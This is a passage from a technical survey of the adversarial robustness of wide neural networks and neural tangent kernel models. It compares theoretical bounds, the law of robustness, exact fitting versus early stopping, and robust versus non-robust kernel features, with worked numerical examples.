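| 4 | 16,384 | 1 | 260 | 1,400 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 360 | 100 | 190,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 16,384 | 1 | 400 | 740,000 | 1 |

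The last column is the root-mean-square response calculated from the starting weights, and it equals 1 at every width and depth. All three results are upper limits, so they do not contradict each other. A quantity can stay near 1 while its upper limit grows as $\sqrt m$, so a growing limit is not evidence that the quantity grows.

Part of the gap arises because the papers measure different things. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues consider the worst perturbation direction, while Zhu and colleagues average over random directions, where the response is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. For MNIST, this explains a factor of 28 of the 260-fold gap in the second row.

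The remaining factor of 9 in Wu and colleagues' bound comes from their treatment of the starting weights. Their proof adds a bound on the starting gradient, $\sqrt{mH}$, to a bound on how much the gradient can change. In this scaling, the starting gradient's actual length is about $\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt m$ is the length of the last layer's weight vector. The proof uses the full length, which assumes that the vector points in the direction that the earlier layers amplify most. Near a given input, the earlier layers map perturbations into a subspace of at most $d$ of the $m$ dimensions, and a random vector has only about $\sqrt{d/m}$ of its length in that subspace. Multiplying $\sqrt m$ by this fraction gives $\sqrt d$, which does not depend on width.

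The conditions of this theorem are also hard to meet. The distance the weights move plus the size of the attack must be below a small constant times $1/(H^6(\log m)^3)$. If each layer moves by $1/\sqrt m$, a network with four hidden layers needs more than $10^{16}$ units per layer, again with constants set to 1.

Huang and colleagues' bound is looser because it multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer. In a wide random network without biases, the Lipschitz constant grows only as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ with depth $L$. The bound is also misleading about initialization. Under LeCun's rule, each middle layer still contributes a factor of 2, so the bound doubles with every added layer, even though the true gradient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

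Both papers also report experiments with adversarially trained networks, and these have to be judged separately from the bounds.

### Experiments with lazy training

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 11 widths, from $2^4=16$ to $2^{14}=16{,}384$ units, and depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They used stochastic gradient descent for 50 passes through the data and minimized the cross-entropy loss, whereas the theorem uses the squared loss.

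To check whether training was lazy, they measured how far the weights had moved relative to their starting size:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l(t)-W_l(0)\|_F}{\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l(0)\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $t$ is the training time. In two-layer networks with He initialization, $\kappa$ was small, stayed nearly constant during training and fell as the width grew, which agrees with lazy-training theory. This check used only two-layer networks, so it does not show that a narrow network of depth 10 was also lazy.

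A small $\kappa$ also does not guarantee that the gradient stays the same. For example, the two-layer networks of Wang and colleagues became robust after their weights moved only slightly.

At all five depths, perturbation stability first rose and then fell as the networks widened. It increased with depth under He initialization but decreased under LeCun initialization. NTK initialization gave curves similar to those for He initialization, except at depth 2. Perturbation stability differed much more between depths in convolutional networks. It was also higher in ResNet-34 than in the shallower ResNet-18, but hardly peaked as these networks widened. Two-layer networks that started with much smaller weights and left the lazy regime had far lower perturbation stability.

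The trends have the predicted directions, but the theorem does not easily explain the peak at depth 2. With $c=1$, this peak should be at a width of 4 units, but the narrowest network tested had 16. A smaller $c$ would move the peak into the tested range, but it would move the other peaks by the same factor, so the peak at depth 10 should still be at 125 times the width of the peak at depth 2. The widest network tested was 1,024 times as wide as the narrowest, a large enough range to check this ratio. Zhu and colleagues discuss the rise and fall of the curves but do not compare the positions of the peaks.

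Differences in output size could explain part of the pattern. The identity implies that a network with larger outputs must have a larger gradient, and under the cross-entropy loss outputs can keep growing after the labels are correct. Networks that train faster could therefore have higher perturbation stability without being easier to fool. A deep LeCun network that has barely trained, which Zhu and colleagues warn is hard to train, would have low perturbation stability because its outputs are small. Separating these effects would require dividing each network's perturbation stability by the size of its outputs and reporting its accuracy alongside.

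### Does initialization change robustness or only the size of the output?

For inputs of length 1, the root-mean-square length of an untrained network's output is $\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2/2}\;\gamma^{L-2}$. Dividing the theorem's bound by this length gives

$$\sqrt2\,\Big(\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1\Big),$$

and all the starting variances have cancelled. The bounds for LeCun, He and NTK initialization therefore differ only because the outputs differ in size.

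For the same random draw, an untrained network without biases also has the same first-order adversarial distance under all three initializations, because rescaling a layer's weights multiplies the output and the input gradient by the same factor. This follows from the definitions and is not a result of Zhu and colleagues. So the exponential benefit of depth under LeCun initialization does not make any of an untrained network's labels harder to change.

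The LeCun bound is too small for some trained networks, because training sets the size of the output through the labels. Suppose a trained network gives an output of length 1 for inputs of length 1, as it would after fitting labels that are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the identity, its gradient in the direction of that output has length at least 1. Random noise then changes the output by at least about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sqrt d$ on average, which is $0.028\,\epsilon$ for MNIST. At depth 10, the LeCun bound for a wide network is only $0.007\,\epsilon$. A larger constant could fix the bound at this depth, but the bound halves with every two added layers, so it must still fail for some deeper network that has fitted its labels.

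The failure occurs because a LeCun network trains exactly like a He network whose output is multiplied by $2^{-L/2}$ and whose learning rate is doubled, as a lemma in the same paper shows. At depth 10 the multiplier is 1/32, so the weights have to move about 32 times further, relative to their starting size, to fit the same labels. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, training is then 32 times further from lazy. That measure falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so returning it to the He network's value would take about 1,000 times the width. Lazy training is therefore least plausible in the deep LeCun networks for which the theorem predicts the greatest benefit.

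If the network is wide enough to stay lazy even with smaller starting weights, those weights could also help by shrinking the random part of the trained function. With squared loss, this function is the minimum-norm interpolant plus a random remainder from the starting function. Changing from He to LeCun initialization multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, which cancels in the interpolant, but the remainder shrinks by a factor of $2^{L/2}$ relative to the labels.

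For a single output with $d=784$ and inputs of length 1, the slope of the starting function is about 28 under NTK initialization, 1.4 under He, and 0.04 under LeCun at depth 10. Fitting a label of $\pm1$ requires a slope of at least 1, so the random slope could dominate the trained gradient under NTK initialization and would be negligible under LeCun. How much of the random slope remains after training depends on how closely the kernel's fit follows the starting function between the training points. NTK initialization also gives the first and last layers a different weight in the kernel, so its interpolant may differ from He's. As the starting function shrinks to zero, the robustness of a lazily trained network depends on the interpolant alone.

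## Do kernel models that fit their data exactly stay robust?

A kernel model that fits noisy labels exactly is usually not robust, and adding parameters does not reliably help. Stopping training early helps, at least when the input dimension is fixed and the number of examples grows. In one more favourable result, a tangent-kernel model becomes less sensitive as it gains parameters, but this requires an unusual nonlinearity and no more training examples than input coordinates, up to a constant factor.

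### How many parameters does a robust fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels closely. Take $n$ training examples with inputs of length about 1 and labels between $-1$ and 1. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so that even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a training error of at most $\sigma^2-\tau$, it has partly fitted the noise, and with high probability

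$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$, which is $d$ times as many.

This "law of robustness" assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ rarely differs from its average value by more than about $\Lambda/\sqrt d$. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other data.

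The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of $\pm1$. The function's values cluster within about $\Lambda/\sqrt d$ of their average, so they cannot often be close to both $-1$ and $1$. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$. With $N$ candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times larger. A model with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like a finite collection of $N$ functions, where $\ln N$ is about $p$ up to logarithmic factors, so a fit is likely only if $\Lambda^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

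A two-layer network of width $m$ has about $md$ parameters, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$. Ignoring constants, the bound for the 60,000 MNIST training images is 7.7 at a width of 1,000 and 1 at a width of 60,000, or one unit per image.

The law describes how the required model size scales but does not give a usable threshold for real networks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) rederives it with explicit constants, including a factor of $1/512$ in front of the square root. Even if the MNIST labels were pure noise, this version would put the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters.

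Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they called highly speculative. In adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is assumed to be 15 to 150 instead of 784. Similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, but robustly trained networks had at most about 1 billion at the time. The agreement on MNIST is weak evidence, because the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten and using all 784 pixels would give 47 million. The experiments also measured test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the law concerns training error and the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant.

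Depth affects the bound only through the size of the weights. For networks with $L$ layers, Bubeck and Sellke first obtain $\sqrt{nd/(Lp)}$, which would favour using parameters for depth instead of width. But the factor $L$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms grows no faster than a polynomial. They know of no example in which depth actually has this effect.

The limit on the weights is necessary for networks with three layers, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. For two layers, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that it is not. For ReLU networks and data from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, the result is

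$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\tau\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\ln\!\big(C(m+1)nd/\tau\big)}}$$

with unspecified constants $c$ and $C$. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this bound in 2021 without the logarithm.

Each ReLU unit creates a kink, a hyperplane where the network's slope changes. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ cannot change its slope by more than $2\Lambda$ at any of them. The Lipschitz constant therefore limits the size of every kink, however large the original weights are. Smooth nonlinearities have no kinks, so this argument does not apply to them.

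### Enough parameters do not guarantee a robust fit

A robust fit exists with about $nd$ parameters. In high dimension, random inputs of length 1 are usually at least 1 apart, and one can place at each input a smooth bump whose height equals the label. The resulting function has a bounded Lipschitz constant and, by Bubeck and Sellke's count, $n(d+1)$ parameters. Shmalo gives a two-layer ReLU network of width $2n$ that also fits the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

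Training is not guaranteed to find such a function. The law also concerns only the function's slope at its steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, therefore studied the functions that training actually finds in two kernel models, and measured their slope at a new input $z$. Their sensitivity is

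$$\mathcal S(z)=\|z\|_2\,\|\nabla f(z)\|_2.$$

If the output has size 1, $1/\mathcal S$ is the first-order adversarial distance as a fraction of the input's length. For an untrained two-layer ReLU network with outputs of order 1, $\mathcal S$ is about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about 20 for MNIST. Bombari and colleagues call a model robust if $\mathcal S$ stays bounded as the dimension and the number of examples grow.

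### Why are random features sensitive at every width?

Bombari and colleagues study a random features model with $m$ units whose last layer starts at zero. They prove that when the trained model fits noisy labels exactly, $\mathcal S(z)$ is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with high probability. This holds for any width $m$ well above $n$ and $d$, even where the law of robustness would allow a bounded slope.

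The proof begins with the noise. The trained gradient is a fixed matrix $A(z)$ times the vector of labels. Because the noise is independent of the true labels, the two parts of the gradient are unlikely to cancel, and

$$\mathcal S(z)\ge\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\|z\|_2\,\|A(z)\|_F.$$

The matrix $A(z)$ combines the inverse of the kernel matrix with what Bombari and colleagues call the interaction matrix,

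$$\mathcal I(z)=\nabla_z\Phi(z)^\top\,\tilde\Phi^\top,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the vector of unit outputs at $z$ and $\tilde\Phi$ contains the unit outputs at the training inputs, minus their average. Column $i$ is the gradient, with respect to $z$, of the centred kernel between $z$ and training input $x_i$. It measures how quickly an attacker can change the similarity between the two.

One can recover the size of this matrix from the linear part of the nonlinearity $\phi$. Let $\mu=\mathbb E\,\phi'(\rho)$ for a standard Gaussian $\rho$. The linear part contributes $m\mu^2\,z\cdot x_i/d$ to the kernel, and the gradient of this is $m\mu^2x_i/d$. Inputs here have length $\sqrt d$, so each column has length $m\mu^2/\sqrt d$ and all $n$ columns together give

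$$\|\mathcal I(z)\|_F\approx m\mu^2\sqrt{n/d},$$

as the theorem states. For $n\ge d$, the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix is at most of order $mn/d$. Dividing by it cancels the width and leaves $\|A(z)\|_F$ of at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which makes the sensitivity at least of order $d/\sqrt n$. The theorem requires $n$ to stay below about $d^{3/2}$, and at that limit $d/\sqrt n$ equals $n^{1/6}$.

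For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and $d=3{,}072$, the estimate $d/\sqrt n$ is about 14, ignoring constants. MNIST has too many images for the theorem, since $784^{3/2}$ is only about 22,000. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinearity, so it covers smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

Two earlier papers had found trade-offs between robustness and memorization, which means fitting the training labels exactly. According to Bombari and colleagues, Dohmatob studied the average squared gradient in random features and tangent-kernel models. For finite networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension, the resulting lower bounds were no stronger than the law of robustness. Dohmatob and Bietti studied networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data, so their trade-off is hard to compare with results about a finite noisy sample.

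### When does the tangent-kernel model do better?

If $\phi$ is even, meaning $\phi(-t)=\phi(t)$, its average slope $\mu$ is zero and the linear part of the random features kernel disappears. Bombari and colleagues show that an even nonlinearity also makes a tangent-kernel model much less sensitive. Their model linearizes a two-layer network with $2m$ units, of which half have output weight $+1$ and half $-1$. Only the first layer trains, so $p=2md$. After an exact fit, with high probability,

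$$\mathcal S(z)\lesssim\ln m\,\Big(1+\sqrt{n/m}\Big)\sqrt{n/m}.$$

For $n$ up to order $m$, this is $\ln m\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the law of robustness up to a logarithmic factor. So with enough parameters, this model has a small sensitivity even when the labels are noisy.

The theorem also requires $m$ to be at most of order $d$. Bombari and colleagues call this condition purely technical, but it means the bound stays small only if $n$ is below about $d$. MNIST has 77 times as many training images as pixels. With $m=d=784$ and constants set to 1, the bound is about 570, far above the value of 20 for an untrained network.

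In the experiments, the synthetic inputs were Gaussian with $d=1{,}000$, and $n$ was 400, 800 or 1,600. Other runs used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Bombari and colleagues compared $\phi(t)=t^2$, which is even, with $\phi(t)=\tanh t$, which is not. On the synthetic data:

- The random features model was much more sensitive with tanh than with the square, and its sensitivity levelled off as the width grew.
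- The tangent-kernel model with tanh levelled off at a sensitivity about ten times that of the square.
- With the square, both models kept becoming less sensitive as they gained parameters.

The difference between the two nonlinearities was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments measured gradients and did not test whether attacks changed any labels.

When the nonlinearity $\phi$ is even, this tangent-kernel model cannot learn a linear function or separate two classes that are mirror images of each other around the origin. Its features are products of a coordinate of $x$ and $\phi'(w\cdot x)$. Both factors change sign when $x$ does, so the trained model satisfies $f(-x)=f(x)$.

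A small sensitivity can also mean that the model outputs almost nothing. With $\phi(t)=t^2$ and a very wide first layer, the kernel is proportional to $(x\cdot x')^2$. If $n$ is much smaller than $d$ and the inputs point in random directions, the kernel matrix is nearly diagonal and the trained function is

$$f(z)\approx\sum_i y_i\,\frac{(z\cdot x_i)^2}{d^2}.$$

For random labels of $\pm1$, the output at a new input is typically $\sqrt{3n}/d$ and the sensitivity is about $2\sqrt{n/d}$. Dividing the output by the sensitivity gives a first-order distance of $0.87/\sqrt d$ times the input's length, which shrinks with dimension at the same rate as for an untrained network. Random labels are an extreme case because there is nothing to predict at a new input, but a bound on $\mathcal S$ still protects a classifier only if its outputs stay of order 1.

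### Why does fitting noise create spikes?

Hou and colleagues study ReLU tangent-kernel models in regression, with inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and a fixed dimension $d$. They measure the adversarial risk,

$$R_A=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)|^2\Big],$$

where $f^*$ is the true function, $\hat f$ the trained one and $r$ the attack radius. Suppose a ball of radius $r$ around a test input contains $k$ training inputs. A function that fits the data exactly passes through all $k$ noisy labels. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the largest of the $k$ errors is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, and an attacker can move the input to the point where it occurs.

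For 1,000 training inputs in the ball and $\sigma=0.3$, the largest error is nearly 1. The number of inputs in the ball grows as $nr^d$, so the adversarial risk is at least of order $\ln(nr^d)$ once $nr^d$ is large. This argument does not depend on the kernel, so the same lower bound applies to every exact fit, whatever the width, depth or initialization of the model.

Hou and colleagues report a related 2026 result by Peng and Yang, who proved that exact fitting inherently damages robustness when the true function belongs to a Hölder class, a standard family of smooth functions.

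A model can have low ordinary test error and still have such spikes. In 2023, Haas and colleagues added a very narrow spike to the tangent kernel, which lets the model fit each noisy label within a tiny region. A random test input almost never lands in these regions, so the ordinary error tends to zero as $n$ grows. Hou and colleagues prove that the model's adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as $\ln(nr^d)$, because an attacker can move an input onto a spike.

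### What does early stopping achieve?

If training stops before the model fits the noise, the wide network reaches the best possible rate. Suppose that $f^*$ has smoothness $s>d/2$, which roughly means that it has $s$ square-integrable derivatives. Hou and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an adversarial risk below the order of

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

and that a tangent-kernel model stopped at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ achieves this order. The first term reflects how much the true function itself changes within the attack radius. The second is the usual error of learning from $n$ noisy examples. The smoothness condition is strong in high dimension, since for $d=784$ the function needs more than 392 derivatives.

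The result carries over to finite networks because the gap between a wide network and its kernel limit is small at all inputs in a bounded region at once, so an attacker cannot find an input there where the gap is large. But the bound on this gap falls only as $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$. With constants set to 1, it is still about 0.5 at $m = 10^{12}$ units.

Hou and colleagues prove the logarithmic lower bound for all training times beyond $n^{1+6/d}$, which is much later than the stopping time. For $n=10{,}000$, $d=10$ and $s=5.5$, the stopping time is about 120 and the lower bound holds after about 2.5 million, again ignoring constants. The theorems do not determine when between these times the risk begins to rise.

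Depth does not change any of these rates in $n$ or $r$. For every number of hidden layers in the analysis, the minimum-norm interpolant comes from the same function space, which has smoothness $(d+1)/2$. The norms for two depths differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can depend on depth. Deeper networks may therefore still be more or less robust than shallower ones at a given sample size.

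Hou and colleagues tested the kernel model at attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 on three problems: a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a noisy function in five dimensions, and medical data with ten variables. In every case the risk first fell and then rose during training. It rose drastically in the one-dimensional problem and levelled off at a high value in the other two. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 100,000 units, trained on 10 points in one dimension, showed the same fall and rise and ended with sharp peaks at the noisy points.

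Only the one-dimensional experiments clearly test the lower bound. With 400 examples and $r=0.05$, $nr^d$ is 20 in one dimension but about 0.0001 in five, where the bound is uninformative. The rise in five dimensions also occurs at $r=0$, so ordinary overfitting explains at least part of it. Averaging predictions over randomly perturbed inputs, after discarding extreme values, kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two problems.

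The law of robustness assumes that a model fits the noise, so it also does not apply when training stops early, at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggested this and cited supporting experiments, but those experiments concerned robust overfitting, which arises in adversarial training and needs a separate theory.

### Can noise be harmless on average and harmful under attack?

The spikes that Hou and colleagues describe arise only when many training inputs lie near each test input. In high dimension, label noise can harm robustness even without such nearby inputs. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove this in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* for linear regression with more parameters than examples, in the setting known as benign overfitting. The minimum-norm fit matches the noisy labels exactly, yet its ordinary risk tends to zero. Its adversarial risk,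 however, tends to infinity for any fixed attack radius, even though the true function has a bounded slope.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose the inputs have a few informative coordinates and $q$ further coordinates of small variance $\lambda$, with $q$ much larger than $n$. The minimum-norm fit uses the small coordinates to absorb the noise, and the weights it gives them have a squared length of about

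$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{q\lambda}.$$

The weights on these coordinates add only $\lambda$ times their squared length, or $n\sigma^2/q$, to the ordinary error. With $n=1{,}000$, $q=100{,}000$, $\lambda=10^{-5}$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the ordinary error rises by 0.001. But the weights have length 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the prediction by 1. As with random weights, the effects of these coordinates mostly cancel at an ordinary input, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

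Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so it is never steeper than the true function. The damage in this setting therefore comes entirely from the noise. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, cannot make both risks small at any penalty strength.

They also state a parallel result for a two-layer tangent-kernel model. Hou and colleagues object that its assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model, so the result adds little evidence about nonlinear kernels.

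### What does a random starting function add?

All the trained models above start with zero output. With an ordinary random start $f_0$, training to an exact fit with squared loss gives

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big(f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big).$$

This is the minimum-norm interpolant plus the random remainder from the starting function. The remainder does not depend on the labels, so better data cannot reduce it.

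A linear model shows how much of the initial function's slope can remain after training. Let $f_0(x)=v\cdot x$ with a random vector $v$, and suppose there are $n$ random training inputs in $d>n$ dimensions. Training can change the weights only within the span of the inputs, so it removes about $n/d$ of the squared length of $v$. With $n=400$ and $d=1{,}000$, the remaining part of $v$ has 77% of its original length. Once the training inputs span all $d$ dimensions, none of the initial slope remains. A nonlinear initial function has further components, which the kernel may reconstruct less well.

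Mirror initialization removes the remainder by subtracting two copies $g_1$ and $g_2$ of the network with identical starting weights:

$$f(x)=\frac{g_1(x)-g_2(x)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two copies stop cancelling once training begins, because the minus sign gives the output opposite weight gradients in the two copies, so their weights move in opposite directions. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ leaves the tangent kernel unchanged. The method doubles the number of parameters and removes only the slope that the trained network would inherit from initialization, so the network can still fit noise and develop spikes.

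### Why do the results point in different directions?

The results for exactly fitted models use different assumptions:

| Result | Examples and dimension | Role of noise | Nonlinearity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | $n$ below about $d^{3/2}$ | proof needs it | smooth, with $\mu\neq0$ | sensitivity grows |
| Bombari and colleagues, tangent kernel | $n$ below $m$, $m$ at most of order $d$ | allowed | even | sensitivity stays bounded |
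| Hou and colleagues | $d$ fixed, $nr^d$ grows | proof needs it | ReLU | risk grows at least as $\ln(nr^d)$ |
| Hao and Zhang | more parameters than examples | proof needs it | none (linear model) | risk grows without limit |

None of these four includes a random starting function, so the starting function does not explain why they disagree. The theorem that lazily trained ReLU networks stay vulnerable does rely on the random slope at the start, which helps explain why the tangent-kernel result is compatible with it.

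Noise alone does not explain it either. The three negative proofs assume noise, but the positive result allows it. In 2021, Donhauser and colleagues also found a negative result without noise, for high-dimensional regression. Hao and Zhang describe that effect as mild, about as large as the sensitivity of the true function.

The positive result avoids the spikes that Hou and colleagues describe because the dimension is high relative to the number of training inputs. When $n$ is at most of order $d$ and the inputs are spread out, no small ball contains several of them. Even with 60,000 points spread uniformly over the cube $[0,1]^{784}$, a ball needs a radius of at least 6.7 to contain one of them on average. An attack of that size would change a typical pixel by 0.24 of the brightness range. Real images lie closer together, but the usual attacks are also much smaller.

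The tangent kernel avoids the unfavourable random features result mainly because an even nonlinearity removes the linear part of the kernel. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry may be essential for robustness. If so, the ReLU tangent kernel would not be robust, since the ReLU is not even.

None of these theorems establishes whether a ReLU tangent-kernel model that fits MNIST exactly is robust. MNIST has too many images for either theorem of Bombari and colleagues to apply, and too few for the lower bound of Hou and colleagues to apply at small attack radii.

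## Which features of the tangent kernel are robust, and which are not?

The predictor of a tangent-kernel model is a sum of simpler functions, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Gradient descent first learns the functions with large eigenvalues, which tend to withstand attacks. The functions with small eigenvalues tend to be steep, so a small perturbation can reverse them, even though some predict the label well. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) found this pattern in two image datasets in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*. The pattern has exceptions, and it describes trained networks only while they stay close to their kernel.

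### Useful features and robust features

The distinction comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function $g$ from inputs to real numbers a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label under the worst allowed perturbation,

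$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation without an attack and a negative one under attack.

Cagnetta and colleagues describe an example by Tsipras and colleagues. One coordinate of the input equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ further coordinates is a Gaussian with mean $10y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1, so it is only weakly correlated with the label $y$. With $d=10{,}000$, each mean is $\pm0.1$, but the average of these coordinates predicts the label almost perfectly because its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.2 can turn a mean of 0.1 into $-0.1$. After scaling, the average's correlation with the label falls from 0.995 to $-0.995$ under this attack, while the first coordinate's falls only from 0.8 to 0.6. A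 classifier trained for accuracy alone will rely more on the average than on the first coordinate.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each to some chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on this set still classified the original test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the classes of unmodified images.

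Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran constructed some from which a network cannot learn anything that generalizes, as Ilyas and colleagues mention. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like features are useful in the same way as natural image features, because if they were, we would expect networks to learn good representations from them alone.

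### Splitting the kernel predictor

Most researchers look for features in the activations of a network's last hidden layer. Tsilivis and Kempe take them from the kernel. Let $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $K(X,X)$ on the training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolant then splits into

$$f_\infty(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i\,(v_i^{\top}Y).$$

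At the training inputs, $f^{(i)}$ equals the component of the label vector $Y$ along $v_i$, whatever the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue affects how $f^{(i)}$ behaves between training inputs.

Two training inputs are enough to see this. Suppose their kernel matrix is

$$K(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value 0.9 means that the inputs are very similar as measured by the kernel. The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.1. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the kernel values between a new input $x$ and the two training inputs, the predictor is

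$$f(x)=\frac{y_1+y_2}{2}\cdot\frac{k_1+k_2}{1.9}+\frac{y_1-y_2}{2}\cdot\frac{k_1-k_2}{0.1}.$$

The factor $1/0.1$ is 19 times as large as $1/1.9$. When both labels are 1, only the first term remains and $f=(k_1+k_2)/1.9$. When the labels are 1 and $-1$, only the second remains and $f=10\,(k_1-k_2)$. Both functions equal 1 at the first input, where $k_1=1$ and $k_2=0.9$. If an attacker lowers $k_1$ by 0.05 and raises $k_2$ by 0.05, the output with opposite labels falls from 1 to 0, which is the decision boundary. The output with equal labels does not change, and even lowering both kernel values by 0.05 reduces it only to 0.95.

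### Why small eigenvalues usually mean steep functions

An eigenvalue equals $\lambda_i=\sum_{j,k}v_{ij}v_{ik}K(x_j,x_k)$, where $v_{ij}$ is the entry of $v_i$ for training input $x_j$. The eigenvalue is large when similar inputs have entries of the same sign and small when the sign alternates between similar inputs. A function that follows an alternating pattern has to change over short distances.

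The slope does not grow as fast as $1/\lambda_i$, however. When two inputs are similar, their kernel values also change in similar ways as $x$ moves, so the difference $k_1-k_2$ is fairly flat. For the linear kernel $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, the length of the gradient is exactly

$$\|\nabla f^{(i)}\|=\frac{|v_i^{\top}Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

In the two-input example, this gives slopes of 1.03 for equal labels and 4.47 for opposite labels, a ratio of $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$. The two inputs are 0.447 apart, so any function that fits the opposite labels 1 and $-1$ exactly must have a slope of at least $2/0.447=4.47$ somewhere. The steepness for opposite labels therefore comes from the data.

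For a linear kernel and $n$ training inputs, the typical size of $f^{(i)}$ at those inputs is $|v_i^{\top}Y|/\sqrt n$. Dividing by the slope gives a first-order adversarial distance of about $\sqrt{\lambda_i/n}$ for this feature on its own. This distance doesn't depend on the labels because, with two classes, they only multiply each feature by a number. That number sets the feature's sign and how much it contributes to the predictor, but doesn't change its shape.

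The same formula explains part of the damage from label noise. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ on average to the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector. For a linear kernel, it therefore adds $\sum_i\sigma^2/\lambda_i$ to the squared slope, and the smallest eigenvalues contribute most. In the simplified example of benign overfitting, this sum gives the squared length of the weights that fit the noise.

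### Why training learns the robust features first

With squared loss and zero output at the start, gradient descent in continuous time multiplies each $f^{(i)}$ by

$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda_it},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The training error along $v_i$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the network fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. In the two-input example, training proceeds as follows:

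| Training time, in units of $1/\eta$ | Learned at $\lambda=1.9$ | Learned at $\lambda=0.1$ | Amplification of the second direction relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 11% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 12 |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 19 |

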